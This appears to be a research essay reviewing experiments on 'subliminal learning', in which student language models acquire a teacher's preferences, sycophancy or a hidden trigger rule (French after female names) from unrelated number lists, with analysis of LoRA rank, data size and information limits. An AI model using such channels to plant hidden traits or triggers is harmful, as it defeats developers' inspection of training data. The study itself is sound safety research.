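*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points to another difficulty. When a teacher loves or hates cats, the student mostly picks up the concept of a cat and little about which of the two the teacher feels. That would be a serious problem for facts. A student might become more likely to mention a city without learning which country it is the capital of, or even whether the teacher had learned that it was a capital or that it wasn't.

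### A behaviour that passes through the body

Madl's other language-model experiment is more like the digit result, because what the student learned from its teacher depended mainly on changes in the student's hidden layers. The teacher, based on Gemma-3-1B, had learned to agree with users' claims even when they were false. The student copied the teacher's probabilities on new claims, using a loss that excluded words such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong".

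A student could appear to have learned this behaviour just by saying "yes" more often. Madl therefore measured the increase in agreement with false claims minus the increase in agreement with true ones. By this measure, the student acquired 63% of the teacher's effect. Leaving out the neighbours of the agreement words only reduced this to 59%, although the same kind of intervention had almost eliminated the preference for a single word.

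Madl then swapped parts between models. A student's body with the original model's output head kept all of the behaviour, while the original body with a trained output head showed essentially none. This also held for Qwen2.5-3B.

So a conditional behaviour can pass through the body even when its most obvious words are missing from the loss. But the training text was still related to the behaviour, because the prompts contained factual claims and the student could learn how the teacher responded to the kind of input that triggered it. A digit student, by contrast, never gets an image of a digit during training. The behaviour also isn't a fact, because one rule covers every claim, the user supplies the answer, and the model could already distinguish false claims from true ones.

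The rule of using French after female names, in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, is a better parallel to the digit result because the training data contained neither names nor French. But that rule was a single new connection, while a list of facts needs thousands of connections, with different answers.

### Does transfer depend on LoRA?

Training all the weights works in the digit network, but several groups found that it failed in language models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students on 10,000 number lists from teachers with a favourite animal. Transfer was strongest at an intermediate LoRA rank and disappeared when they trained every weight. When the favourite animal was a cat, students mentioned cats in 10.7% of answers at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8 and 1.2% at rank 256, compared with 9.5% before training. If subliminal learning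 were an artefact of LoRA, the digit network would be a poor model of it.

More recent experiments suggest that the contrast comes from the amount of data and the learning rate. Lawrence Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, reproduced the peak by using one learning rate for all ranks. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, low ranks transferred the preference well, but rank 256 and full training failed on 10,000 examples. With 250,000 examples, every LoRA rank transferred the preference, and full training came close to matching them as the data grew towards a million examples. Tang and colleagues also got transfer with full training and plain gradient descent, in a model of 160 million parameters.

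Data might matter so much because the language model gets far fewer numbers per weight than the digit student did. Kitkana and Arora's digit student got 120,000 independent numbers from its teacher for about 270,000 weights, or nearly one for every two weights. The language model has over seven billion weights, and its ten thousand lists of up to ten numbers contain at most 100,000 numbers. That leaves vastly more ways to fit the lists without acquiring the trait, and a low LoRA rank rules out most of them. This can't be the whole explanation, because Feng also found that transfer grew with the rank in one type of training on preference pairs.

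Choosing a rank could be harder for facts than for preferences. A low rank helps preferences transfer because they are simple changes. But in the linear picture, $n$ facts with unrelated questions and answers need up to $n$ directions, so a very low rank could exclude most of them. A high rank would need far more data. The limit is less strict in real models, which have many layers and can combine a few directions in complicated ways. None of these experiments measured how many directions a list of facts would need.

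Nief and colleagues also found that the preference was often tied to the text around the number lists, which may matter more for facts. Qwen students trained with their default system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen", mentioned cats in 39.0% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 2.6% when tested with an empty one. Switching on the LoRA changes only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect, and switching them on everywhere except that word removed most of it.

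Nief and colleagues connect this to how a model's early layers, on reading a name, tend to add information about whatever the name refers to. Through this process, training on number lists may attach a fondness for cats to "Qwen". The preference then appears in the test because the test prompt also contains "Qwen". A fact about a person would presumably have to be attached to that person's name, which unrelated training text doesn't contain.

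Students can sometimes overcome this obstacle. Dubiński and colleagues' students responded to female names that were missing from their training data. These researchers trained only the attention layers, whereas Nief and colleagues also trained the feed-forward layers, where the effect of "Qwen" was concentrated. It is unclear whether this explains the different results.

### How much information would facts need?

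Behrens and Zdeborová's GPT-2 teacher learned 6,000 random sequences, each with one of 1,000 labels. A list like that contains

$$6000 \times \log_2 1000 \approx 59{,}800 \text{ bits}$$

A single steering vector can't hold a list of this size. In Qwen2.5-7B, a vector added at one layer has 3,584 entries, which at 16 bits each contain 57,344 bits. Even if the model could use every bit, for most such lists there would be no vector that reproduced the whole list. Blank and colleagues found that a single vector is enough for much of a preference, but their explanation would need something more to cover a list this long.

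The student's LoRA is probably large enough to store the list. At rank 8 on all the main layers of Qwen2.5-7B, it has about 20 million trainable weights, more than 300 for every bit in the list.

Number lists also seem to have ample capacity, but nearly all of it is taken up by the randomness of sampling. In Feng's freshly generated data, the first number of each list had an entropy of about 9.6 bits. If the others vary as much, 10,000 lists of ten numbers contain about 960,000 bits, 16 times as many as the facts require. Nearly all of those bits would be there whatever the teacher had learned, and a student can learn the facts only from the part that depends on them.

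That part can be tiny. If $P$ is the teacher's distribution for the next token and $Q$ is the original model's, then on average a sampled token contains at most

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_w P(w)\,\log_2 \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

bits of information about what the teacher learned. Suppose again that learning raised the probability of "river" from 10% to 10.1% and left the relative probabilities of all other words unchanged. The divergence is then about 0.000008 bits. If every token showed a shift of this size, conveying the whole list would take at least 7.5 billion tokens. With a rise to 11%, it would take about 77 million. Dubiński and colleagues' largest set of number lists had 4.5 million lists, or 45 million numbers at ten per list.

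Passing on a preference takes much less information than passing on facts. Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number came first in 10,000 lists from a biased teacher. They then wrote new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, so that the order of the numbers meant nothing. Students trained on these lists acquired 40 to 92% of the preference that the original lists had conveyed in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo models. If the numbers run from 0 to 999, a table of how often each one came up in 10,000 draws can hold at most about 4,800 bits. That is enough to pass on a liking for dogs, but too little to contain a tenth of the 6,000 facts.

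Students can learn from fewer distinct texts when they copy a teacher's exact probabilities instead of its sampled outputs. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, copying the probabilities on a few hundred texts, reused many times, gave about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 texts did. Feng's students trained on sampled numbers and needed new examples. They did worse after 40 epochs on 10,000 lists than after two epochs on 25,800 lists.

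But even many exact numbers don't guarantee that a student will learn what they imply. The student in Dubiński and colleagues' random-function experiment copied up to 32 probabilities at each position in 260,000 responses. Because the probabilities at each position add up to one, at most 31 of them are independent. That gives up to about eight million independent numbers if each response had only one position. The function had only 420 weights, or 3,360 bits at eight bits each, yet even the best student's $R^2$ was only 0.38.

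The missing information may hardly affect the teacher's answers to unrelated prompts, or those answers may contain it in a form that gradient descent doesn't use. After all, Kitkana and Arora's digit students could copy their teacher just as closely without learning to read digits.

Storing about 340 random facts, each with 1,000 possible answers, would take as many bits as storing those 420 weights. The facts would probably be harder to pass on, because a small error in a stored fact can turn the right answer into an unrelated one, while a small error in the function's weights makes every prediction slightly worse.
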